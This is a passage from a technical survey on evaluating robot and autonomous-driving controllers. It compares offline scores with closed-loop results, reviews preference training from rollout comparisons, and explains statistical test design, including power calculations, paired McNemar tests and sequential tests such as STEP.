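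NAVSIM and Bench2Drive differ in more basic ways. NAVSIM's recorded traffic doesn't react, so a car can cut in front of another without making it brake. Each NAVSIM test starts from a situation that a human driver reached, whereas a car in Bench2Drive has to continue from wherever its own driving has taken it. Bench2Drive's simulator also needs steering, throttle and brake commands, and converting a planned path into these adds errors. Developers usually train a design separately on each benchmark's data, so its two scores usually come from different trained networks.

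Errors that accumulate over an episode can reverse an offline ranking. Suppose one version of the pushing arm chooses a good action in 99 percent of recorded states, and another does so in 98 percent. If a single bad action ruins an episode of 100 steps, the first version succeeds in 37 percent of episodes and the second in 13 percent. But if the second version recovers from three out of four of its bad actions, its success rate rises to 61 percent. Recordings of good runs contain few states that require recovery, so an offline score would still rank the first version higher.

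A sub-score also stops being informative once every system does well on it. All eight driving systems scored at least 99.9 for comfort, and their no-collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5. Progress scores varied much more, and their rank correlation with the driving score was 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the no-collision score. Dropping comfort and time to collision from the formula left the overall correlation at 0.90. With only eight systems, though, the gap between 0.83 and 0.90 amounts to two more misordered pairs.

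### Checkpoints of one driving model

Developers often need to choose between checkpoints of their own model. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for a system that proposes 64 paths and follows the one it scores highest. They sampled 20 checkpoints across two variants of the model, all from the second half of training, and compared several offline measures with results on Bench2Drive.

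The overall offline score and the progress measure were positively correlated with driving performance. The no-collision, time-to-collision and comfort measures were negatively correlated with it, so checkpoints that looked safer and smoother offline tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the collision measures mislead because recorded traffic does not react to the car, and that the comfort measure misleads because it penalises hard braking, which the many hazards in Bench2Drive require.

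These results are tentative. With 20 checkpoints, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and the study tested seven offline measures against two closed-loop results, so some correlations could exceed that threshold by chance. Two measures can also be correlated merely because both change as training progresses.

The no-collision measure correlated positively with closed-loop performance across the eight designs but negatively across these checkpoints, so a correlation found in one kind of comparison may not hold in the other. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which prediction loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one family of models, but not across families. The iPad results suggest that even within one family, some measures can rise as closed-loop performance falls.

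### When prediction improves and control collapses

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) studied a world model for LunarLander, a game in which a craft must land softly between two flags. They collected 872 episodes flown by people, trained the model on 750 and held out the other 122. A planner then used the model to choose actions, searching in rounds like the planner in *Traj-LeWM*. They saved 100 checkpoints per training run and tested each in 20 episodes.

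In one run, the average return, smoothed over neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at +153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after pass 380, even though the prediction error on held-out recordings kept falling. The same happened in five of eight runs that differed only in the random seed. Among five runs compared late in training, the one with the worst prediction loss had by far the best return, +189.

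With the same seed and settings, training collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. On the first, the return peaked at +99 and averaged −32 over the last ten checkpoints. On the second, it peaked at +168 and ended at +158. Smolyanskiy and Shock could not identify which difference in training caused the collapse.

One diagnostic was originally reported to predict the collapse. It measures how much of the model's reward prediction depends on features that the next observations could reveal. Its correlation with the return was −0.71 in the first run studied, but ranged from −0.71 to +0.79 across further runs. Both positive and negative correlations occurred among the collapsing runs and among the healthy ones. The claim that this diagnostic can select good checkpoints has been withdrawn.

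They then widened the search to 27 offline measures, including several kinds of prediction error, and summarised each in four ways, such as its final value and its trend. This gave 108 candidate predictors for 17 training runs. With so many candidates, a strong correlation is likely to appear by chance, so they shuffled the closed-loop results among the runs and recorded the strongest correlation that any candidate produced. None of the real correlations passed this test. The strongest had an absolute value of 0.82, but on 12 new runs the same predictor's correlations with the two closed-loop outcomes were only −0.17 and −0.09.

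One reason may be that the recordings don't test what the planner depends on. The penalty for a crash is 100 points. The model predicted a loss of about 80 once it had seen the crash, but only 7 to 10 when predicting it 25 steps ahead. The planner therefore steered mostly by the small rewards along the way and had little warning of a crash. Healthy and collapsing runs both had this flaw, so it doesn't explain why some collapsed.

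None of the eight runs on the Reacher arm-control task collapsed, so the failure isn't universal. For LunarLander, Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small number of closed-loop tests. But if a developer picks the policy with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the policy's performance. In one case, the best of 20 checkpoints averaged +217 on the episodes used to select it but only +190 on new episodes.

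### Reward models for language: selection and training

Language-model researchers can compare many more systems, because running a language model takes far less effort than running a robot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

The first test was *best-of-N selection*. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the quality of the picked answers well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

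Predicting the results of training was harder. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The benchmark identified some of the weakest reward models. But the suitable reward models produced policies that performed about equally well, even though their benchmark accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%.

Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results. Performance dropped when the reward model and the policy were built from different starting models, even though both belonged to the Llama family. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

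### Does it help to ignore harmless errors?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, propose that ranking accuracy predicts training results poorly because some ranking errors do no harm, and some even help. In their simplified setting, each possible output has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more likely. Training changes the logit at a rate of

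(probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose the pushing arm puts the block on the target in 1 percent of its attempts, stops just short in 30 percent and misses in 69 percent. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The logit for reaching the target rises at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the logit for stopping short rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, which is 26 times as fast. The arm may therefore learn to stop short almost every time and then take a very long time to improve further.

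If a faulty reward model scores stopping short as badly as a miss, the average falls to −0.98, the logit for reaching the target rises at 0.020, and the logit for stopping short falls slightly. The error speeds up learning because it steers the policy away from a mediocre result. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the initial policy produces the best output rarely enough.

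A similar effect occurred in a language model trained to follow two instructions in each answer. When it received half the reward for following just one, it sometimes learned only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it could learn both. In other cases, however, partial rewards worked well or even succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

They define a *harm-aware* accuracy on this basis. It ignores a ranking error if every rejected output scores below the policy's current average, because training will generally make such outputs rarer anyway. For example, if the average is 0.5, scoring a rejected output at 0.3 and the preferred one at 0.2 doesn't count as an error.

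To test this measure, they trained each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so no single comparison is strong evidence that harm-aware accuracy predicts better. The evidence comes from seeing the same result across language models and data sets.

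Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts did.

### Which of these findings apply to robots?

The advice to test a reward model on the kind of behaviour the policy produces should carry over to physical control, because training changes that behaviour. The robot experiments described earlier suggest the same. The attraction to mediocre results also seems plausible for a robot that often gets close to its goal but rarely reaches it. However, the proof covers a policy that makes one choice from a finite list, while many robot policies make hundreds of choices from a continuous range. Shang and colleagues expect that reward errors may affect longer tasks in additional ways.

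The strong result for best-of-N selection is less likely to transfer to robot control. The task ends once a reward model picks one of 16 finished answers, but a robot's planner has to choose again from the state its previous choice produced, so it can reach situations the benchmark never covered. The effect of building the reward model and the policy from the same starting model also has no direct counterpart when the two are different kinds of network.

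### Following the plan is not the same as succeeding

Developers of physical controllers often measure how closely a system follows its plan. This measure can also mislead, as *InfCoiL* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found with a simulated human figure that moves objects. A planner generates the desired movements, and a controller drives the joints to follow them. An episode succeeds if the figure's pelvis and the object both end within 30 centimetres of their goals.

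The first two versions below plan the whole movement once. Zou and colleagues call these versions open-loop, but they ran them in the simulator, so their results are not offline scores. The other versions plan again repeatedly from the state actually reached. Tracking error is the average distance from the planned movement:

| Version | Success | Body tracking error | Object tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
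| One plan | 49.2% | 9.40 cm | 18.08 cm |
| One plan, supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 9.69 cm | 18.00 cm |
| Repeated planning | 56.1% | 7.25 cm | 16.10 cm |
| … with trained planner | 57.0% | 7.75 cm | 16.36 cm |
| … with trained controller | 73.4% | 8.44 cm | 14.67 cm |
| … controller, then planner | 77.2% | 8.90 cm | 14.76 cm |
| … controller, planner, controller | 81.2% | 8.87 cm | 14.21 cm |

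Among the five versions that plan repeatedly, those that followed the planned body movements more closely tended to succeed less often. The rank correlation between tracking accuracy and success is −0.90 for the body and 0.80 for the object. Five versions are very few, but the difference makes sense because the goal includes the object's position but not the figure's exact posture.

The value of a better planner also depended on the controller. Training the planner online, using the results of complete runs, raised success by 0.9 points with the original controller and by 3.9 points with the trained one. Zou and colleagues suggest that the original controller could not carry out the improved plans. A score computed for the planner alone would not reflect this dependence. Training the controller alone for longer lowered success from 73.4 to 72.0 percent.

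### When an offline score is a useful filter

An offline score can be too weak to pick the best system and still help a team decide which systems to test. Suppose a team has 20 versions of the pushing arm's controller and enough robot time to test five of them accurately. It could simply deploy the version with the best offline score. Or it could test the five best-scoring versions and deploy the winner. If both offline scores and true performance are normally distributed, the expected advantage over an average version, in standard deviations, is roughly:

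| Correlation | Deploy the top offline score | Test the top five |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Testing all 20 versions would give 1.9. With a correlation of 0.4, the filter recovers more than half of the difference between testing five random versions and testing all 20. The filter does considerably worse than choosing five at random if the correlation is −0.4.

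The team therefore needs evidence that the correlation is positive for the kind of systems it is comparing. Results from other laboratories' designs are weak evidence about checkpoints of its own model. If the team tried many offline measures and kept the best, it must also confirm that measure on new training runs, as the LunarLander study did. The filter works best when the versions differ widely and the recordings resemble the situations in which those versions will be used. It becomes less reliable once training or a planner's search optimises the score.

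The correlation can also change as the systems improve, because the differences that are easy to detect disappear first. A team can check for this by including one or two low-scoring versions in each round of closed-loop tests. If these repeatedly do as well as the top-scoring versions, the offline scores are no longer filtering out worse controllers.

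## When has training on rollout comparisons improved control?

Several teams have trained a controller on comparisons and then measured better performance in closed loop. Testing before and after training does not show that the comparisons caused the improvement. Preference training makes rejected actions less likely, but it also makes preferred actions more likely, as imitation does. If the pushing arm improves after training on pairs of good and bad pushes, it may have improved only by copying the good ones.

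### Comparisons or just more good examples?

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents that act in text games. They took a successful run, restored the game at up to five points along it, and asked a larger expert model for up to three alternative actions at each point. The expert then played the game to the end from each alternative, which produced several branches from the same state, each labeled a success or failure.

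Direct diversity optimization (DDO) applies the DPO loss to pairs in which one branch succeeds and the other fails. When both branches succeed, DDO sets the target odds between them to the square root of the odds under the frozen copy, so a preference of nine to one becomes three to one. This keeps more than one successful route available.

For comparison, Ko and colleagues trained the same starting model to imitate only the successful branches. After the same number of optimiser steps, its success rate averaged 0.64 over two games, against 0.96 for DDO. With 7.3 times as much training, imitation reached only 0.72. Both models learned from the same successful branches, so extra exposure to good behaviour cannot explain DDO's lead. DDO also used the failed branches and the rule for balancing successful ones.

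The gap of 32 points still overstates what the comparisons achieved, because imitation left the model worse than before. The starting model had already learned from the original successful runs, and its success rate averaged 0.86:

| Training | BabyAI (navigation) | BabaIsAI (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DPO, pairs from separate runs | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DPO, branches from restored states | 0.84 | 0.94 |
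| DDO, pairs from separate runs | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DDO, branches from restored states | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Ordinary DPO on the branches gained about 3 points over the starting model, which could be chance. DPO on pairs from separate runs made the model worse. To build those pairs, Ko and colleagues took a success and a failure at the same task, found the first decision where they differed, and treated the successful run's action there as better. Almost 80 percent of these decisions came in the first fifth of the run. The real mistake may have come much later, so many labels probably marked a harmless action as worse. With restored states, more than half of the decisions came in the second half of the run.

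In a third environment, a simulated shopping website, DDO completed 18 of 50 purchases and the starting model completed 13. This difference is too small to be conclusive. DDO requires a simulator that can restore states, and Ko and colleagues did not test it on continuous control or in environments with random events.

Imitation was a much stronger baseline on a physical robot arm. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) improved a policy that plugs in Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors. A person took over when the arm needed correcting. For each ten-step stretch of human control, the researchers generated the ten steps the policy would have taken from the same state, and labelled the human's steps as better. They left the policy unchanged and used the learned preference score to adjust its actions as it generated them.

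| Method | Successes in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 138 |
| Critic trained on outcomes of whole runs | 152 |
| Imitation of the human corrections | 169 |
| Learned preferences | 181 |

Imitation alone produced 31 of the 43 additional successes. The remaining lead of 12 is suggestive, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The critic had the same network design as the preference model but learned only from whether whole runs succeeded. The credit problem could explain its weaker result, but so could its different training recordings.

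Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, asked people to compare paths for a mobile robot. Each pair showed two paths over the same camera image, so both had the same starting conditions. The four candidates for each image were the recorded path, two rotated copies of it, and one that took account of which side the annotator favoured. The robot never drove the other three. The full data set contains more than 1.1 million comparisons. A reward model trained on part of it predicted annotators' preferences on held-out recordings with 83.01 percent accuracy.

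The researchers then fine-tuned three navigation policies on the recorded paths, on the paths that won most comparisons, or on the learned reward. A four-legged robot ran each version five times in each of three scenarios with pedestrians and obstacles. The successes out of 15 were:

| Policy | Recorded paths | Winning paths | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| ViNT | 2 | 3 | 4 |
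| OmniVLA | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| *Total of 45* | *9* | *22* | *25* |

Imitating the winning paths accounts for 13 of the 16 additional successes. The learned reward added the other three, which could easily be chance. Some of the benefit may also come from the fourth candidate, which a person helped design. Offline results were misleading for ViNT. Training on winning paths reduced its near-collisions on recorded images by 26 percent, but on the robot it succeeded only once more than before, and collisions and interventions increased in two of the three scenarios.

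### Labels from progress instead of people

A program can generate the comparisons if its labels depend on what the controller did and not on where it started. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) measure a rollout's progress by comparing its images with the frames of a successful demonstration, which they treat as milestones. At each frame of the rollout, a milestone's coverage is the larger of two numbers: its coverage one frame earlier, and the frame's similarity to it (scored from 0 to 1) multiplied by the current coverage of the previous milestone.

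A rollout therefore scores well on a late milestone only if it has covered the earlier ones, and coverage never falls.

Suppose one clip takes the pushing arm from 70 to 75 percent progress, and another takes it from 10 to 40 percent. Adding up the progress at every step favours the first clip, which again gives an advantage to a lucky start. Luu and colleagues remove this advantage by scoring each clip by the progress it gained, which is 5 points for the first and 30 for the second.

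They tested this on five simulated manipulation tasks, starting from policies that succeeded about 40 percent of the time. For each task, they collected 500 of the policy's own rollouts and added about 120 demonstrations (80 for Tool Hang). Each success rate below averages three seeds with 50 episodes each:

| Task | Before training | Labels from summed progress | Labels from progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
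| Lift | 44.0% | 32.0% | 96.7% |
| Can | 42.7% | 70.7% | 89.3% |
| Square | 39.3% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Transport | about 40% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| Tool Hang | about 40% | 41.3% | 56.0% |

On Lift, labels that favoured late clips made the policy worse than no training at all. With the corrected labels, a quarter of the rollouts was enough for most of the improvement:

| Rollouts | Lift | Square |
|---|---|---|
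| 125 | 92.3% | 65.7% |
| 250 | 96.0% | 69.7% |
| 375 | 94.7% | 71.7% |
| 500 | 96.7% | 72.0% |

When Luu and colleagues trained on rollouts alone and used the demonstrations only to measure progress, success on Lift fell to 32.7 percent, but success on Can and Square still improved.

They also discarded pairs with similar scores. A stricter threshold made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer of them. The policy did best at an intermediate threshold and much worse at the strictest one, where the labels were almost perfect.

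The comparison with imitation is clearest for GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained robot model that Luu and colleagues trained on ten household tasks at once. They had only five demonstrations and 20 rollouts per task, and compared only clips that began at nearly the same level of progress. Training on these comparisons raised the success rate from 50.5 to 72.1 percent over 1,500 test episodes. Imitating the demonstrations and the rollouts that the simulator identified as successful reached 64.8 percent.

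In these robot studies, imitating good behaviour recovered between two thirds and four fifths of the gain. Ranking also didn't help when none of the policy's rollouts were good. When the task was to put two coffee pots on a stove, none of the 20 rollouts succeeded, and success stayed below 4 percent with either method.

### A learned cost alongside the planner's own

The planner of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, scores each predicted path by the original distance between its endpoint and the goal, plus a preference-trained cost for the whole path. After each pass through the training data, the researchers ran the planner on 200 start-goal pairs to collect new failures for the comparisons.

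To test the learned cost offline, they paired successful and failed runs with the same start and goal and nearly equal endpoint distances. The original score could hardly separate these pairs. The table shows how often the learned cost ranked the success first, followed by closed-loop success rates:

| | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the offline test | 94 | 30 | 207 | 106 |
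| Correct order | 85.8% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 83.0% |
| *Success in closed loop* | | | | |
| Original planner | 96% | 74% | 86% | 87% |
| Preference-trained model, distance only | 98% | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| Preference-trained model, learned cost only | 78% | 69% | 94% | 80% |
| Preference-trained model, both | 99% | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The combined score did better than the original planner on all four tasks. Each task had 150 test queries, which is enough to make the gain on Cube convincing but not the gain on Push-T. The three seeds changed the queries, so the results do not show how much success varies between training runs.

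When used alone, however, the learned cost made the planner worse on three of the four tasks, even though it ordered at least 83 percent of the test pairs correctly. Those pairs excluded the easy cases that endpoint distance already handles, which a planner also has to handle. The accuracy therefore measured what the learned cost could add to the original score, and was weak evidence of how well it could replace that score.

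Preference training also changed the encoder that turns images into embeddings. The changed encoder alone raised average success from 85.8 to 89.0 percent, and adding the learned cost to the score raised it to 93.5 percent. On a physical arm, the new planner reached its target in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10, which Huang and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence.

### New comparisons throughout training

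Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. They repeatedly collected new 1.25-second clips, compared some of them and refitted the reward model, using 1,000 comparisons in all. They did not match the clips' starting states.

The reward model averages five networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. With μ for the predicted total reward of a clip and σ for its uncertainty,

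P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

When the networks disagree strongly, the prediction moves towards one half. The policy also receives a bonus for visiting states where they disagree, which leads it to behaviour the comparisons have not yet covered.

In the main test, a program judged the comparisons using a hand-designed reward. The best policies reached 88.4 percent of the return PPO achieved when trained directly on that reward. Preference PPO, a standard method, reached 55.2 percent with the same number of comparisons. The evidence for this advantage is weak, because the returns were 382 ± 81 and 239 ± 157 over only three seeds. A simulated walking task gave a clearer result, with 815 ± 43 against 719 ± 9. Both methods collected new comparisons during training, so fresh data cannot explain the difference.

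The person who had designed the reward then judged 1,000 comparisons by eye. Labelling and training together took less than five hours. Excluding ties, these judgments agreed with the designed reward only 60.7 percent of the time, yet a policy trained on them flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram quadrotor. Policies from the other three training methods also flew the loops, so the real flights are evidence that the skill transfers, but not that any one method is better. Human comparisons alone were also enough to train a policy to fly a vertical figure-eight, for which Merk and colleagues had written no reward.

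### Better on average, much worse for one passenger

Comparisons can improve the average result and still cause a serious failure. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, used them to adjust a planner's cost to the passenger:

w_v · (speed shortfall) + w_M · (motion sickness) + w_a · (acceleration)

The planner also had a fixed penalty for collision risk. After every eight simulated drives, each lasting up to one minute, a program compared pairs of drives by the passenger's average emotion score and updated the three weights. At least one drive in each pair was new.

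The passengers were simulated too. Alice's score depends only on speed, while Bob's balances speed against acceleration and sickness. Zoey's also rises with speed, but drops to −1,000 or lower once sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Mo and colleagues gave each passenger three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. They compared the initial, equal weights with those learned from 256 drives, using the same four test drives for both. The average emotion scores before and after learning were:

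| Passenger | Low susceptibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 17.34 → 18.82 | 19.82 → 20.07 | 17.94 → 19.84 |
| Bob | 15.43 → 15.49 | 15.85 → 15.10 | 13.78 → 14.09 |
| Zoey | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.75 → −33.25 |

The mean score rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but individual drives often did not improve. For Alice at low and medium susceptibility, only one drive in four improved. For Bob at medium susceptibility, three drives improved, but the fourth lost about 4.3 points, which lowered the mean.

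Zoey's result at high susceptibility comes from a single drive in which her sickness stayed at or above the threshold for 7.75 seconds. That drive had an average score of −135. A weighted sum lets the planner accept slightly more sickness to go faster, but it cannot impose a hard limit on sickness. The verdicts also don't record how large a loss was, as in the earlier example of the risky push.

Results were also mixed on Luo and colleagues' physical robot. Training on Robometer's reward raised successes from 13 to 21 in 120 trials, but it made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

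### What do the successes share?

Three features recur in these studies: pairs with a common start, rollouts from the controller's own recent behaviour, and a clear difference in outcome.

| Study | Common start | Controller's own behaviour | Clear difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Same state | No, a larger model's | Success against failure |
| Tang and colleagues | Same state | Yes, against human actions | Assumed from the correction |
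| Seneviratne and colleagues | Same image | No, drawn paths | Not required |
| Luu and colleagues | Same progress, GR00T only | Yes, collected once | Close pairs removed |
| Huang and colleagues | Same start and goal | Yes, new failures each round | Success against failure |
| Merk and colleagues | No | Yes, throughout training | Not required |
| Mo and colleagues | Same lane and speed | Yes, throughout training | Not required |

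No feature appears in every row. Zoey had problems despite fresh data. In *Event2Reward*, progress relations within a run helped policies more than comparisons of successes with failures, so a clear difference in outcome was not enough.

Comparing papers cannot establish which feature caused an improvement. The studies differ in their tasks, policies, numbers of pairs and room for improvement. Luu and colleagues deliberately started near 40 percent success, whereas the original planner already solved 96 percent of Push-T queries. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures, so unpublished failures may have had the same features.

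Experiments that change one ingredient within a study are better evidence. Replacing pairs from separate runs with branches from restored states raised DPO's success by 8 points in one of Ko and colleagues' games and by 16 in the other, although this also changed which decisions the pairs covered. In Huang and colleagues' study, adding the planner's own failures to artificial pairs raised average success only from 87.3 to 89.0 percent when planning still used endpoint distance alone. Luu and colleagues' threshold experiment suggests that training on pairs of clips that differ more helps only if enough pairs remain.

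## How should a closed-loop test be designed to detect an improvement?

Many of the gains in these studies were too small to distinguish from chance. Reported failures are also uncertain, because when a newly trained controller succeeds no more often than the old one, the training may have failed or the test may have been too short to reveal an improvement.

Suppose the pushing arm's old controller succeeds in 50 percent of episodes and the new one in 60 percent. If a team runs each controller 20 times, the new one will have fewer successes than the old one in about one such comparison in five. A standard significance test will detect the improvement only about 10 percent of the time.

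### How many trials does it take?

For independent trials, the number per policy that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_B − p_A)²

where p_A and p_B are the true success rates.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
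| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 356 trials per policy for telling 60 percent from 70.

Robotics teams rarely run that many trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs each policy 50 times per task on hardware and 200 times in simulation, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy is which. By the formula above, 50 trials can reliably detect a rise in success rate from 50 to 76 percent, and 200 trials can reliably detect a rise from 50 to 64 percent. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

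### Pairing the trials

Running both controllers from the same starts reduces the number of trials needed, because matched rollouts make clearer comparisons. Each start then has one of four outcomes: both controllers succeed, both fail, only the new one succeeds (a *fixed* pair), or only the old one succeeds (a *broken* pair). Only the fixed and broken pairs, called *discordant*, show a difference. If neither controller is better, each discordant pair is equally likely to be fixed or broken. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

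Suppose a new controller succeeds from six more of 64 starts than the old one. The p-value is 0.03 if it fixes six failures and breaks no successes, but 0.39 if it fixes 20 and breaks 14. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design scientific instruments, therefore reports both counts of discordant pairs, where only one controller succeeds, as well as the p-value. It also calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, because the usual approximation is unreliable when few pairs are discordant.

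If a fraction q of n pairs is discordant, the smallest difference that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about

2.8 · √(q / n)

With 30 percent of pairs discordant, this gives:

| Pairs | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 64 | 19 points |
| 128 | 14 points |
| 256 | 10 points |
| 400 | 8 points |

Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent then takes about 235 pairs, instead of 385 independent trials of each controller. The saving depends on how much the starting conditions affect the outcome. If they had no effect, half the pairs would be discordant, and the test would need about 390 pairs.

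### The noise floor

The same controller gives different results when run twice from the same starts. The size of this difference is the *noise floor*. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) measured it while editing the weights of a simulated robot's policy to correct a misunderstood instruction. Two runs of one edited policy each succeeded in 21 of 64 episodes, but their outcomes differed in 18 of the 64, or 28 percent. In other reruns of unchanged policies, outcomes differed in 38 to 58 percent of episodes.

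In one case, the unedited policy put a box of butter on a box of raisins in 14 of 16 episodes, but in only 8 of 16 when rerun from the same seeds. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for this difference, although the policy had not changed. Abbas and Seraj made dozens of comparisons, so we should expect a few false positives at the 5 percent level. Their main result was far larger than this run-to-run variation. One edit raised success from 27 to 106 of 128 episodes, fixing 81 failures and breaking 2 successes.

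Rerunning only the failures makes any remedy look effective, because some of them would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a network that takes over briefly when a simulated robot gets stuck. In a hammering task, 63.5 percent of the failed episodes succeeded when rerun with the network, but 43.2 percent succeeded when the researchers reran the original policy alone. Over all episodes, the gain was 13.5 percentage points.

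The disagreement between runs came entirely from the policy's random choices. When Sheng and colleagues fixed those as well, three runs of 100 starts agreed every time. Fixing the choices removes this noise from a test, but they kept it because the policy would also act randomly in use.

They also found that the original policy's success rate ranged over 14.5 points across eleven rounds of the same test, when chance alone would have produced a range of about 9 points. They could not identify the cause. A team should therefore alternate between the old and new controllers in the same session, instead of comparing a new result with one from an earlier session.

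A simulator can also fail to reproduce the conditions it is supposed to hold fixed. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes a robot's situation partway through a task, checks for this before admitting a policy. It replays 8 to 40 runs without any change and compares them with the originals.

### New starts and new training runs

For the same number of trials, using more starts gives a more precise estimate of the success rate than repeating trials from the same starts, as Sakib's formula for several rollouts in one episode showed. Suppose the arm succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies between starts with a standard deviation of 30 points. One attempt from each of 400 starts gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Ten attempts from each of 40 starts, which is also 400 trials, give a standard error of 5.1 points.

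In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) compared how well two robots in different laboratories opened the doors and drawers of randomly arranged shelves. They calculate that giving both robots the same arrangements for half of the comparison would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 33 to 26 points for doors and from 23 to 18 points for drawers, at a 10 percent false-positive rate. This assumes that a hard arrangement is equally hard for both robots. They recommend keeping some arrangements separate so that developers cannot tune a robot to a known test.

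All these trials compare two particular controllers. Testing whether one *training method* is better than another requires several training runs of each. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, found that the score changed when one trained policy was retested and also when it was retrained with a different seed.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these sources of variation separately by training two kinds of network 30 times each on a simulated search task. About ten pairs of training runs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success, but about a hundred pairs would be needed if each run were recorded only as having "acquired" the task or not. Small fluctuations around the threshold can flip this yes-or-no result, and evaluation noise caused 76 percent of the variation in it.

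### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If a team checks the results as they arrive and stops once the new controller is clearly ahead, an ordinary significance test will produce more false positives. If two controllers are equally good and the team applies a 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points, it will find a "significant" difference at least once about 19 percent of the time.

*Sequential tests* allow repeated checks. STEP, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, requires the team to choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate in advance. It then spreads the permitted risk evenly over the trials. With a maximum of 100 trials per policy and a 5 percent rate, the chance of having wrongly declared a winner is at most 1 percent by trial 20 and 5 percent by trial 100. Before testing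 begins, an optimisation program calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point while staying within these limits, whatever success rate the policies share.

In a towel-folding test on a physical robot, one policy succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials and another in 92 percent. The sequential test STEP would have identified the better one after 19 trials of each. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two other sequential methods and 1,500 for the full fixed-size test. STEP saves no trials when two policies perform similarly. With success rates of 59 and 68 percent, it had not reached a decision after 100 trials per condition, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would require a maximum of about 500.

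STEP uses only each policy's total number of successes, so it doesn't benefit from pairing. N-SCORE, an extension by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, works from the difference in each pair of trials and accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task completed. It resembles a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the new policy will do better. After each pair, the gambler's money X changes to

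X · [ 1 + ξ · (new score − old score) ]

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction staked. The test may adjust ξ using earlier results but must set it before seeing the next pair. If the new policy is no better, the expected change is zero or negative, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Stopping when X reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent, however often the team looks. This remains true if the two trials in a pair share a start, since sharing it does not change the expected difference.

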